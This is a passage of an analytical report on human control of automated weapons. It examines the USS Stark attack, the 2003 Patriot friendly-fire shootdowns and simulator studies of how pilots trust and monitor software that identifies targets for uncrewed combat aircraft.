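On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. Both hit, killing 37 sailors, and the ship never fired a weapon.

The case looks like a good test because the Stark's Phalanx gun had modes much like those of an armed unmanned aircraft. The Phalanx is radar-controlled and can find and shoot down incoming missiles by itself when the crew sets it to automatic. Unnamed officials said in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark’s Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning* that in manual mode it should track a target and sound an alarm, but won't fire.

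Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the official investigation, which the Department of the Navy (2018) has released with the section of opinions blacked out. The findings of fact are mostly readable, and they include the state of the ship's defences:

| Defence | State during the attack |
|---|---|
| Phalanx gun | In stand-by throughout |
| Launchers for chaff, which confuses a missile's radar | Unarmed until about the last minute |
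| Main radar for aiming missiles | In stand-by and never used |
| Second aiming radar | Searching, and locked on to the Mirage only in the minute the first missile hit |
| Anti-aircraft missiles and 76 mm gun | Available, but nobody assigned them a target |

Several people were also out of place. The technician who operated the Phalanx had gone to the toilet about twenty minutes earlier and hadn't returned. Nobody was running the weapons control console, and the ship's second-in-command was sitting at it and had to move when an officer came to take over.

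The crew had known about the Mirage for about an hour. At 21:03, when the aircraft was 43 nautical miles away, a radar operator asked to send it a standard radio warning. The tactical action officer, who was running the watch in the combat information centre, replied "No, wait". Two minutes later the Mirage turned towards the ship, and nobody in the centre noticed. The officer spotted the turn at about 21:07, around the time the first missile left the aircraft. He had someone call the captain, ordered radio warnings and sent the other officer to the weapons console. The first missile hit at about 21:09.

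The officers were allowed to do much more than this. Their rules gave a commander the right and the responsibility to defend the ship against an attack or the imminent threat of one, and stated, "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." Crews were also supposed to ask potentially hostile aircraft to identify themselves, and to take stronger steps if they got no answer. The rules that Sharp quotes contradict the Christian Science Monitor's *Attack on Stark shows US military isn't `trigger-happy'*, published soon after the attack, which reported that the ship had to be sure it was under fire before it could shoot back.

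There is only weak evidence that the officers misunderstood these rules. The Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says* reports that the captain, Glenn Brindel, told reporters that Iraqi aircraft counted as friendly and that he could fire only if one showed hostile intent. His second claim is close to the actual rules. In the readable findings, nobody says they wanted to fire but thought they couldn't.

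Sharp did find one false belief about permission. Members of the crew thought they couldn't fire the Phalanx for training or calibration unless the ship was in an approved gunnery area. They hadn't fired it since 22 March, and a required calibration firing was overdue. The missed firing might have affected how well the gun worked, but the false belief didn't stop anyone from ordering it to fire that evening.

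There is even less sign that the crew expected the Phalanx to fire by itself. Brindel said he normally kept it in manual because in automatic it might shoot at friendly aircraft, so he knew that someone had to act before it could fire. He also said the crew were switching it from manual to automatic when the first missile hit, whereas Sharp found that it was in stand-by throughout the attack. If Brindel really believed it was in manual, he was wrong about its mode and may have expected an alarm that did not come. But he was speaking three days after losing 37 of his crew, and Sharp found that Brindel had been in his cabin until the first missile hit.

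The officers' beliefs about the ship's readiness are better evidence of a mismatch. Brindel, the captain, thought the ship was at readiness level Condition III Yellow. The tactical action officer, the weapons control officer and a radar operator all thought it was at Condition III White. Michael Vlahos explains in a 1988 article for the U.S. Naval Institute that the weapons control officer had therefore not set up his console as Yellow required. Brindel was relying on a readiness level that the people under him didn't know they were supposed to maintain. The same mismatch could arise when control of a CCA passes to someone else.

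A fully prepared console would have saved time after 21:07, but it wouldn't have made anyone notice the turn at 21:05. The more direct reason Sharp found for the watch's long delay was that the tactical action officer and others assumed the Mirage would pass harmlessly, no closer than 11 nautical miles, and gave little or no thought to whether it might attack. They began collecting data for a routine report instead.

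The Stark case is closest to the belief that a target report is wrong, but the report was accurate. The crew knew that the aircraft was an Iraqi Mirage and that it could carry Exocets. They were wrong about what its pilot would do. They had some reason to be relaxed. According to Vlahos, the Iraqi air force had flown 330 similar missions in nine months without attacking an American warship. But those missions had struck 40 other ships, and American intelligence officers had warned the crew about indiscriminate attacks.

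Under the decision rule, someone who put the chance of an attack at 5 percent was right not to shoot, because pL would be 5 and (1 − p)F would be 190. But the rule favors a radio warning, which does almost no harm if the aircraft is innocent. If a warning had an even chance of turning an attacker away, it would be worth 0.5 × 0.05 × 100 = 2.5 and would take only a few seconds. The officer's low estimate of the danger was therefore a poor reason to delay the warning.

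Another American crew in the Gulf had done better under similar conditions three days earlier, when an Iraqi Mirage came within 39 miles of the destroyer USS Coontz. Vlahos reports that the crew asked the Mirage to identify itself, turned the ship so that its weapons could bear, put a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff. The Mirage never turned towards the ship, so the crew didn't have to decide whether to fire. But they had felt free to prepare, which makes it hard to blame the Stark's inaction on a lack of permission. Vlahos accepts that Brindel had the authority to act earlier but argues that "Authority, however, does not equal expectation". He thinks briefings that stressed avoiding political incidents may have made crews slower to see a threat.

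Sharp mainly blamed leadership. A passage quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark’s Skipper Blames Faulty Radar* says Brindel "failed to provide combat-oriented leadership" and let the ship's readiness against air attack collapse. Another Los Angeles Times article, *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*, quotes Sharp's conclusion that the ship's weapons and sensors could have defended it "if properly employed". Brindel later admitted problems with the watch but blamed the radars and electronics. Vlahos also thinks it unclear whether the sensors gave a timely warning of the missiles, and says the Phalanx might not have been able to engage them at the angle they came from.

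The Stark is therefore poor evidence that false beliefs about modes or authority cause withheld fire commands. The investigation points mostly to a misjudged threat, absent crew members and low readiness. The detail most relevant to unmanned aircraft is that the Phalanx was in stand-by, so an order to fire would not have been enough. Someone had to change its mode first, as with an aircraft in hold mode, and nobody did so in time.

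After the attack on the Stark, commanders in the Gulf received revised rules emphasising that they could defend themselves before being shot at. Parks regards the Stark as a failure to follow procedures, not a failure of the rules. In Parks's account of July 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after mistaking it for a fighter. Investigators listed thoughts of the Stark among the human factors in that decision. The revised rules made it clearer when commanders could fire, but the Vincennes crew's mistake was in identifying the aircraft.

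### When holding fire is the right decision

Letting a target go is a justified refusal, rather than a failure to give a needed command, when the commander knows what the aircraft will do, knows that the decision is theirs, and decides that the shot isn't called for.

Parks gives an example from August 1981, when American ships and aircraft exercised in the Gulf of Sidra, which Libya claimed as its own waters. On the first day, Navy fighters made about 30 intercepts of more than 100 Libyan fighters. Parks judges that all the Libyan aircraft gave clear signs of hostile intent, which was enough under the rules for the American commander to order an attack. But the commander chose to wait for a hostile act before shooting. On the second morning, two Libyan jets fired at two American F-14s, whose crews shot both attackers down.

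Other Libyan forces were still close by, including a missile boat with a missile door open, within range of the destroyer USS Caron. The Caron's crew had already worked out how to hit the boat, and an armed American attack aircraft was circling above it. Parks thinks the Americans could have treated the boat as hostile and attacked, but they held fire. The boat closed its missile door and left at high speed.

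To an observer, the Caron's crew holding fire would look much like the hypothetical CCA pilot doing the same. But explaining the situation would have changed only the pilot's decision. The Caron's crew already knew that they had a working weapon and permission to use it. The pilot would have given the order as soon as they heard that the aircraft was waiting for one.

The outcome is a less reliable test. If the missile boat had fired, the decision to spare it would have looked terrible, but it could still have been reasonable given what the crew knew. Parks cites a court that, after the Second World War, judged a German general on the facts reasonably available to him at the time, even though it found his decisions wrong in light of what later became known.

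For a CCA's commander, those facts include the information about the aircraft in the display and the briefing. If both indicated that the aircraft would fire by itself, waiting was reasonable, but the commander still did not give a needed command. It would be unfair to blame the commander, but if an investigator recorded the case as a justified refusal, the display and briefing would go uncorrected for the next pilot.

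## When does a wrong belief let a weapon fire that nobody meant to fire?

A force can reduce missed chances to fire by teaching its crews to fire early and trust their equipment. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army had taught both to its crews on Patriot, a ground-based system whose missiles shoot down aircraft and other missiles. During the invasion, US crews engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and, by the Army's count, destroyed them all. They also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Between the two shootdowns, an American fighter pilot attacked a Patriot radar.

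Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of experience with Patriot, describes the system in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Its semi-automatic mode works like consent mode, and its automatic mode works like veto mode. Engineers took the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and identification is harder. When it entered service in 1984, the Army told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to handle each step.

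By 2003, the crews' main task was to stop ballistic missiles. They had no role against enemy aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. But they could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

### An aircraft that did not answer

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile on their display, coming straight at them. They queried it with IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio system that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They fired, and their missile killed both of the Tornado's crew.

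The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the findings of the British board of inquiry. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display, so the crew did not know that their aircraft wasn't identifying itself. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered missiles from around the world instead of the known threat from Iraq, and they were so broad that the descending Tornado met them.

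The crew had about a minute to decide, and the board thought the software would probably have reclassified the track as its path changed if they had waited. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the time at less than ten seconds. The two times may be measured from different moments, but neither source explains the difference. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a nearby battery to relay messages from headquarters. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was largely on its own, not that its software fired by itself.

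The Ministry of Defence does not say which mode the battery was in. Hawley writes that commanders afterwards made changes so that Patriot could "remain in automatic engagement mode", which suggests it was already in that mode, but the British board says the crew launched the missile. Either way, the crew meant to engage what they saw. They misidentified the target, but no one has reported that they misunderstood what Patriot would do, so a clearer mode display would not have saved the Tornado. The shootdown was still an unintended engagement under the Pentagon's definition, because nobody meant to target an aircraft.

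US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement. It found no negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board listed those rules among the causes of the accident.

The crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg made a similar mistake in the Red Sea in December 2024, when they mistook two US Navy F/A-18Fs for cruise missiles and fired at both. One aircrew ejected before the missile hit, and the other missile passed just behind its target. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the sailors on watch did not know the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system wasn't working. The Navy's investigators also found faulty data links, too little training with the rest of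 the strike group, and calls to cease fire that the crew ignored or did not hear. They still judged the captain's decision to fire wrong given the information available.

An IFF failure is most dangerous when the crew don't know about it. Suppose they think a track is equally likely to be hostile or friendly, and that 99 in 100 friendly aircraft answer a working IFF while hostile aircraft never do. If the track doesn't answer and they believe the IFF is working, they should put the chance that it is hostile at 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 99 percent. But if the IFF is dead, the lack of an answer is no evidence, and the chance is still 50 percent.

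### The pilot who fired at a Patriot

On 24 March, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar but hurt nobody. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reported that the battery had locked on in preparation for firing. Central Command's first statement, in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*, mentions the lock but not any preparation to fire.

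The Defense Science Board described the battery as "believed to be an enemy surface-to-air missile system". Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, likewise thought the pilot probably knew that a missile radar was tracking the F-16 but may not have known whose it was. An article on the website Trench Art quotes another pilot who said that Patriot crews were "locking us up on a regular basis" and now had one fewer radar. The quotation shows that some pilots had come to see Patriot as a threat, but not that the pilot who fired recognised the radar.

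Very little evidence exists about which mode the battery was in. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) reports, without naming a source, that the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic. If so, the Patriot could have fired with nobody at the controls. No public record exists of any order given at the battery or of how long the pilot had to decide.

A pilot cannot tell from a radar lock which mode the other system is in. An unmanned aircraft in hold mode may still track targets, so a friendly pilot who didn't recognise it could reasonably fear an attack from an aircraft that was unable to fire.

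### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the Tornado accident, commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before Patriot fired. According to Hawley (2017), they left the system in automatic mode but had crews put their launchers in standby, so nothing could launch until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April 2003, Patriot crews near Karbala reported an incoming Iraqi ballistic missile. No missile was coming, and Hawley attributes the false track to radar interference. The tactical director, running the engagement from the battalion's command post, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for a ballistic missile and instead found a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its carrier. The jet's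 pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

On this account, the effect of the order depended on the mode. Once the software had classified the track as a ballistic missile, the possible outcomes were:

| Launchers | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Standby | No launch | No launch |
| Ready | No launch until an operator authorises it | Launch, unless an operator stops it |

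Making the launchers ready is only a preparation in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it amounts to a fire command. Hawley writes that the director either did not know the mode or forgot it in the rush. The director thought a decision to fire was still to come, but whoever left the batteries in automatic mode had in effect already made it. The workaround also hid the mistake, because Patriot does not fire in either mode while the launchers are in standby.

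Central Command published only a summary of its investigation. According to the summary, as quoted in NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a copy of an NBC News story, the command centre ordered the battery "to launch status" and two missiles were launched. It mentions no separate order to fire, which fits Hawley's account. The investigators also found that soldiers had violated the procedures for obtaining launch status, but gave no details.

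The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) instead reports the same summary as saying that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. If that is right, the director meant to fire and nobody misunderstood the order. The quoted wording is better evidence than a reporter's paraphrase, but it doesn't mention automatic mode.

Hawley was in a good position to know, because his team read documents from the boards of inquiry, whose reports are classified, and interviewed people familiar with the system. But he published this account 14 years after the accidents and cites no document for the order. His accounts also differ. In 2007 he wrote that the system had misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, as Central Command also found, whereas in 2017 he described a false track and an interceptor that came across the jet by chance. In *Not by widgets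 alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), he wrote that the standby practice began after both accidents, not between them.

The order to make the launchers ready is therefore well supported, but the main evidence that the launch was automatic is Hawley's statement. He is probably right, since an automatic launch would explain how a change of status could lead straight to a launch, but the public record is not enough to be sure.

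No public source gives the time available to decide, though it was evidently short. According to the Post, a second battery picked up the supposed missile seconds after the first, and the matching reports made everyone more confident. White's father, citing Navy officials, said the missiles destroyed the jet less than ten seconds after White saw them launch.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because Patriot operators can abort a missile in flight and the board thought there was enough evidence to abort this one. Hawley considered this hindsight. If his account of the order is right, the director would have had within seconds to realise that a missile was in the air and then doubt a track that two batteries had reported. Central Command said in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted.

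### Why the crews believed the display

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, then the Army's air defence chief, asked the Army Research Laboratory to explain the accidents. He was worried about what he called operators' "absolute trust in automation". Hawley's team found that the Army had encouraged this trust through a Patriot culture that emphasised reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system without question. Earlier tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but operators' training did not cover this.

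The Army's board of inquiry criticised the "rote drills" in crew training and concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews with such limited training. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Hawley argues that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever its mode, because the crew will accept whatever it recommends.

The crews' trust was easy to understand, because the software was nearly always right. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of the campaign, and Patriot crews shot down two of them. But Iraq fired so few missiles that these two mistakes made up 18 percent of the 11 US engagements. An operator who had watched thousands of friendly aircraft pass safely could have wrongly concluded that a missile symbol was almost certain to be correct.

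Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, so he had some reason to see the accidents as proving him right. But the British board also listed crew training among the causes, noting that the Army taught crews to trust the system and gave them little practice at spotting false alarms. The Defense Science Board agreed that operators needed more control, but it also blamed poor IFF performance and weak data links between air defence units, so even a sceptical crew might have lacked the information to show that the display was wrong.

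### Did the changes make crews slower to fire?

After White's death, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from engaging anything without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this "took Patriot out of the fight", because there is often too little time to get permission to shoot at a ballistic missile. No more Iraqi missiles came, so nobody found out whether the rule would have let one through. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

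The Army later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. Like standby, it prevents automatic launches, but it lets the launchers stay ready, so readying one no longer also acts as a command to fire. The Army also changed its training to teach crews to question the system's identifications. The press release *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* lists better software and satellite radio links to headquarters among the improvements.

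Another proposal was to move the firing decision from two people in a van to a larger team at the battalion's command post, who could see more of the airspace. When the Army tested this arrangement along with new software in 2006, shots at friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". Hawley wrote in 2007 that the Army still had to show that the team could decide quickly enough.

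No published study compares how quickly crews fired before and after these changes, so it is unknown whether the changes slowed them down. An extra approval must take some time, but better data links could save time elsewhere. Hawley also warns of the opposite error, in which operators trust the automation too little and a large missile attack overwhelms them.

A rough calculation shows how much delay might be acceptable. Suppose an extra check stops a share s of wrongful shots but also causes crews to miss a share m of real missiles. With two wrongful shots and nine real missiles, as in 2003, the check is worth having if

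2sF > 9mL

where, as in the earlier decision rule, F is the loss from a wrongful shot and L the loss from leaving a hostile target alone. If F is twice L, a check that stops half the wrongful shots is worth having as long as it lets through fewer than 22 percent of real missiles. If the two losses are equal, the limit falls to 11 percent.

The balance is different for anti-radiation missiles. The only target that US crews engaged as an anti-radiation missile in 2003 was in fact the Tornado, so a check on those shots would not have stopped any valid intercept. One case is too few to set policy, but it suggests requiring consent for some types of target even if ballistic missiles leave no time for it.

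### What carries over to unmanned aircraft

The Air Force's rule for CCA rules out veto mode, so it should prevent an exact repeat of the F/A-18 accident as Hawley describes it. But a similar accident could happen in consent mode if the aircraft stores approvals. Suppose a pilot approves an attack on a hostile jet, then switches the aircraft to hold because an airliner is passing behind the target. A minute later the pilot switches back to consent, only to be ready. If the software has kept the earlier approval, the aircraft fires at once. The Air Force's rule seems to allow this, as it does with an approval given before a handover.

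The commander of a CCA will also depend on software to identify distant targets, and may have less than a minute to question an identification while flying another aircraft. Matching reports could mislead the commander, as they misled the Patriot crews. Two CCA that run the same software could easily make the same mistake, so a matching report from the second would be much weaker confirmation than it appeared.

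A commander of unmanned aircraft may be under less pressure to fire than the crew that shot down the Tornado. That crew thought a missile was about to hit them, and their battery couldn't move out of the way. A commander whose unmanned aircraft is under threat can order it to turn away, and if that fails, the loss is a machine. This advantage disappears when the threat is to the commander's own fighter.

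A CCA's software may also differ from Patriot's. Patriot classified tracks by written criteria, so the British board could identify the criteria that were too broad and recommend narrowing them. If a CCA uses software trained on data to identify targets, there may be no written criterion to correct. Engineers would have to test the software against many kinds of friendly aircraft to find out which it is likely to mistake for enemies.

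## How do pilots' trust and attention change which targets they engage?

The Patriot crews in 2003 fired at friendly aircraft because they believed the information on their displays. A CCA commander will have to judge similar information from aircraft far ahead, often without time to check it all. Researchers have put people in roughly that position in simulators, using software whose accuracy the researchers could set.

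Researchers can't tell whether a pilot's trust is calibrated without knowing how often the software is right and what the pilot does with its reports. Asking pilots how much they trust the software is easier, but their answers may not match what they do. Reliability depends on the task. Software that is excellent at telling a radar from a decoy may be poor at telling a fighter from an airliner, and a pilot who learned to trust it on the first task could trust it too much on the second.

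### Real radars and decoys

*Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) reports the experiment closest to commanding a CCA. Twenty-eight people used an F-16 simulator with a tablet for directing four simulated CCA. Half were pilots with a military background and an average of about 1,600 flight hours, and the other half had little or no flying experience. Participants had to destroy enemy air defence radars and leave decoys alone.

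Each person flew four missions of up to 15 minutes, with five tracks in each. For every track, the tablet combined the four aircraft's sensor data into a confidence score from 0 to 100 percent. A score above 80 percent meant high confidence that the track was a real target and, under the exercise's rules of engagement, counted as a recommendation to attack. Participants could also open each aircraft's own sensor data to check the combined score. After attacking a track or dismissing it as a decoy, they saw a message showing whether they had been right.

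If the score were an accurate probability, an 80 percent threshold would be right if a wrongful shot were four times as bad as a missed target. At a score of 80 percent, the expected loss from holding fire (0.8 × 1) would equal the expected loss from firing (0.2 × 4). That threshold seems too cautious when the track might be a decoy, since hitting one mostly wastes a missile, and much too lax when it might be an airliner.

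The researchers controlled whether the scores were correct. To increase workload, they also made some fishing boats turn hostile in two of the missions, so participants had to steer around them.

| Mission | First three recommendations | Last two recommendations | Hostile boats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | Right | Yes |
| 2 | Right | Right | Yes |
| 3 | Right | Wrong | No |
| 4 | Wrong | Wrong | No |

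Scielzo and Lin describe these sequences alongside their results. Their design table lists different sequences for missions 3 and 4, but if the table were correct, people would have trusted a system that was always wrong about as much as one that was always right.

Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 on the tablet during each mission. Trust averaged 3.82 in missions 2 and 3, where eight of the ten recommendations were right, and 2.37 in missions 1 and 4, where only two were. Participants also followed the recommendations more often and identified more tracks correctly in missions 2 and 3. The differences between missions were large, accounting for more than half of the variation in each measure.

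Some of the improvement in accuracy would have happened regardless of how much participants trusted the system. A participant who followed every recommendation would have been right 80 percent of the time in missions 2 and 3 and 20 percent of the time in the other two. The result therefore doesn't show that trust improved anyone's judgment of targets.

The link between trust and behaviour was weaker. Trust ratings given during missions had no significant correlation with how often people followed recommendations or how accurate they were. Scores from a longer questionnaire after each mission had correlations of 0.48 and 0.41 with these measures, respectively, although the first covers only 71 of the 112 missions. Even these correlations may not mean that trust changed what people did, because a good system would raise trust, compliance and accuracy together.

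For decisions to fire, the biggest gap is that Scielzo and Lin report overall accuracy and don't separate missed radars from decoys struck. Two pilots can have the same accuracy and make very different mistakes. In this invented example, each sees 50 real radars and 50 decoys:

| Pilot | Radars struck | Radars missed | Decoys struck | Decoys left alone | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 35 | 15 | 5 | 45 | 80% |
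| Eager | 45 | 5 | 15 | 35 | 80% |

Suppose two pilots each classify 100 contacts with 80 percent accuracy. The cautious pilot misses 15 radars and strikes 5 decoys, while the eager pilot misses 5 radars and strikes 15 decoys. If a missed radar counts as a loss of 1 and a struck decoy as a loss of 0.2, the cautious pilot loses 16 and the eager pilot loses 8. If the "decoys" were friendly radars and striking one counted as a loss of 2, the cautious pilot would lose 25 and the eager pilot 35. A squadron therefore can't tell from overall accuracy which kind of pilot it has, or whether more trust in the CCA would help.

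The pilots were also much older than the other participants, averaging 50 against 33, so differences between the groups could come from age as much as flying experience. The pilots also started out more willing to trust automation in general. The researchers acknowledge that the hostile boats may not have been demanding enough to test workload. Higher reported workload was associated with lower accuracy and less compliance, but only in mission 1.

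CAE USA, which develops military training, employed both researchers and paid for the study. The paper also recommends a trust measure that Scielzo had earlier helped to validate. These ties are a reason for independent researchers to repeat the study, but they would not easily explain why people trusted a system less when it kept giving them wrong answers.

### First impressions

Scielzo and Lin found that the system's accuracy at the start of a mission anchored people's trust, which did not change significantly when accuracy changed partway through. In mission 3, participants would therefore still have trusted the system, which had been right three times, when it gave them two wrong recommendations. In mission 1, they would have been inclined to doubt two correct ones.

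If this happens in combat, the order of a CCA's correct identifications and false alarms could affect which targets survive. A commander might not look closely at a fourth track, which is an airliner, after the CCA has correctly identified three fighters, or might let a real attacker through if the CCA's first three alerts were false.

However, the experiment can't show whether trust depended on first impressions or on the overall share of right recommendations. Mission 3 had three right recommendations followed by two wrong ones, and mission 1 had three wrong followed by two right. Someone who gave all five equal weight would also trust the system more in mission 3. A mission with two right recommendations followed by three wrong ones would be a better test. If trust stayed high, the start of the mission would be the likely reason.

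Pilots can also reasonably be slow to change their minds after so few recommendations. Three correct answers in a row are weak evidence that software is reliable, because software that is right 70 percent of the time will produce them in 34 percent of cases (0.7³), compared with 73 percent for software that is right 90 percent of the time. Similarly, a single mistake doesn't show that a good system has become a bad one. In mission 3, however, a pilot may need to notice a change before there is enough evidence to be sure of it.

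Trust seemed to reset with each mission. Scielzo and Lin suggest this was because the system was so unpredictable from one mission to the next, and they expect impressions to last longer with a system that is consistently good or bad. A pilot who had flown fifty missions with an accurate CCA might then be slower to notice a fault than anyone in the experiment.

### One faulty aircraft among four

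A commander of several aircraft also has to decide how much one aircraft's mistake should lower their trust in the others. *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, by Mator and Piper, traces this question to a 2009 study by Keller and Rice, who found that errors by one unreliable aid lowered people's trust in reliable ones. Researchers call this the pull-down effect, or the contagion effect. In a formation of four CCA, it could lead a pilot to hold back three reliable aircraft because the fourth is unreliable.

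Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory, Janine Mator and colleagues tested this with fighter pilots in *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?* Dolan's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* (2024) reports that the 13 participants were experienced pilots, some retired and some still flying. Each flew six scenarios in a cockpit simulator with four CCA. In four of the scenarios, one CCA made an error, which Mator and Piper describe as lagging behind in formation before correcting itself. If the pilot didn't report the error within 20 seconds, an air battle manager pointed it out. The pilot then picked one of the four CCA to strike a ground target.

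The faulty aircraft did not significantly reduce the pilots' trust in the other three. Pilots reported higher workload for the faulty aircraft and lower workload for aircraft they trusted more. The researchers also gave some formations two types of CCA, called "SNAKE" and "LION", to see whether this would help pilots keep their opinions of the aircraft separate, but it made no clear difference.

This is encouraging, but with only 13 pilots, the study could have missed a modest pull-down effect. Lyons told Dolan that the findings need to be repeated with other samples and in other settings. The error was also a mild, easy-to-see flying error, and a pilot who watches an aircraft fall behind and catch up learns little about whether it can identify a target.

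Trusting each aircraft separately isn't always correct either. If one CCA lags because of a weak engine, the pilot has no reason to doubt the others. But if it labels an airliner as a bomber, and all four aircraft run the same identification software, the pilot should trust all four less. The pilot therefore has to know which parts the aircraft share, which pilots in the experiment could not have learned from the type names or the lag.

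### Where pilots look

A wrong report leads to a wrong engagement only if nobody catches it, so attention matters as much as trust. Suppose the software's reports are wrong for 20 of 100 tracks, and a careful check catches four out of five errors. On average, a pilot who checks a random quarter of the tracks will miss 16 errors, while one who checks three-quarters will miss eight. But the second pilot does three times as much checking, and some targets may leave range before it is finished. Well-calibrated trust would help the pilot focus those checks on the reports most likely to be wrong.

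Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, had nine evaluation pilots fly nine combat scenarios in the air. An autonomous agent controlled the pilot's own aircraft in a dogfight while the pilot managed the mission and monitored the agent. The researchers recorded eye movements, workload and performance on the management task.

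The researchers proposed three signs of trust that a computer could track during a flight: whether the pilot disengaged the autonomy, how much the pilot looked across to check on it, and how hard the pilot was working. They compared these signs with ordinary trust questionnaires.

Highland and colleagues had not yet sorted the trust they measured into appropriate trust, overtrust and undertrust, which seriously limits what a squadron can learn from the measurements. Rarely checking a very reliable system may be a good use of a pilot's time, but checking an unreliable one just as rarely is risky, and the pilot's eye movements could look identical in both cases.

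In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell (2026) measured where pilots looked and tried to change it. Pilots went through real combat manoeuvres in an aircraft that autonomous agents appeared to control, while working on other tasks related to the fight. They did this with and without a system designed to help them divide their attention. With the system, they performed better, reported more trust and had a lower workload. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, funded part of the work.

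The better performance is the most useful of these results. More trust would be an improvement only if the autonomy were reliable enough to justify it, and a good attention system should sometimes make pilots trust the autonomy less. A stronger test would include autonomy that gets worse during the flight and measure whether pilots start checking it sooner.

Both experiments also concern a pilot inside the aircraft that the autonomy flies, whereas a CCA's commander may have to watch four distant aircraft on a display. Smith and Schnell provide evidence that better-directed attention can help a combat pilot, but what is best to focus on could be quite different when the aircraft is forty miles away.

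### What people say and what they do

In a US Army experiment, pilots who said they trusted the automation more did not use it more (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025, *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*). The 17 Army aviators did four jobs at once on a computer: tracking a target, managing resources, monitoring systems and answering communications. They did this four times, for about five minutes each time. They could hand any job to the automation themselves, or accept a prompt to do so when their performance dropped.

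The automation was about 90 percent reliable in two of the trials and 70 percent reliable in the other two, but the aviators used it at similar rates at both levels. Neither their general willingness to trust automation nor their stated trust after each trial predicted how much they used it. Ranes and colleagues call this a "belief-behavior gap".

Workload and the type of task were better predictors of aviators' use of the automation. Aviators were more likely to hand over tracking and resource management without a prompt, and more likely to accept a prompt when they were busy. Their average workload rating was 20.8 when they accepted a prompt and 15.9 when they did not. Using the automation more improved their scores but did not make the work feel easier.

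The result about prompts suggests that overload could cause opposite mistakes in different designs. A busy commander may never order an attack if the CCA waits for them to select a target and give the order, but may approve an attack too quickly if the CCA proposes one. This prediction needs testing, because the Army task had no weapons and pilots may be more careful when a wrong answer could kill someone.

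A second Army experiment had a more realistic task. For *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wilson, Long and colleagues recruited 22 operators of Shadow and Gray Eagle drones. Each operator spent an hour searching a simulated area for an important target. Meanwhile, a separate aid alerted the operator to possible armoured vehicles, and the operator had to confirm or reject each alert. The aid was 90 percent accurate for half of the operators and 70 percent accurate for the rest. The less accurate version gave false alarms 30 percent of the time.

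The researchers found no difference in trust between the groups on two standard questionnaires. But operators with the better aid rated it as more consistent and were more inclined to say they would believe it over themselves when unsure. The two groups differed most among tired operators, who were especially trusting of the better aid and especially distrustful of the worse one. However, the researchers divided 22 people across three levels of fatigue and two levels of accuracy, so each combination had fewer than four people on average. They had planned to recruit 34 before the pandemic interfered.

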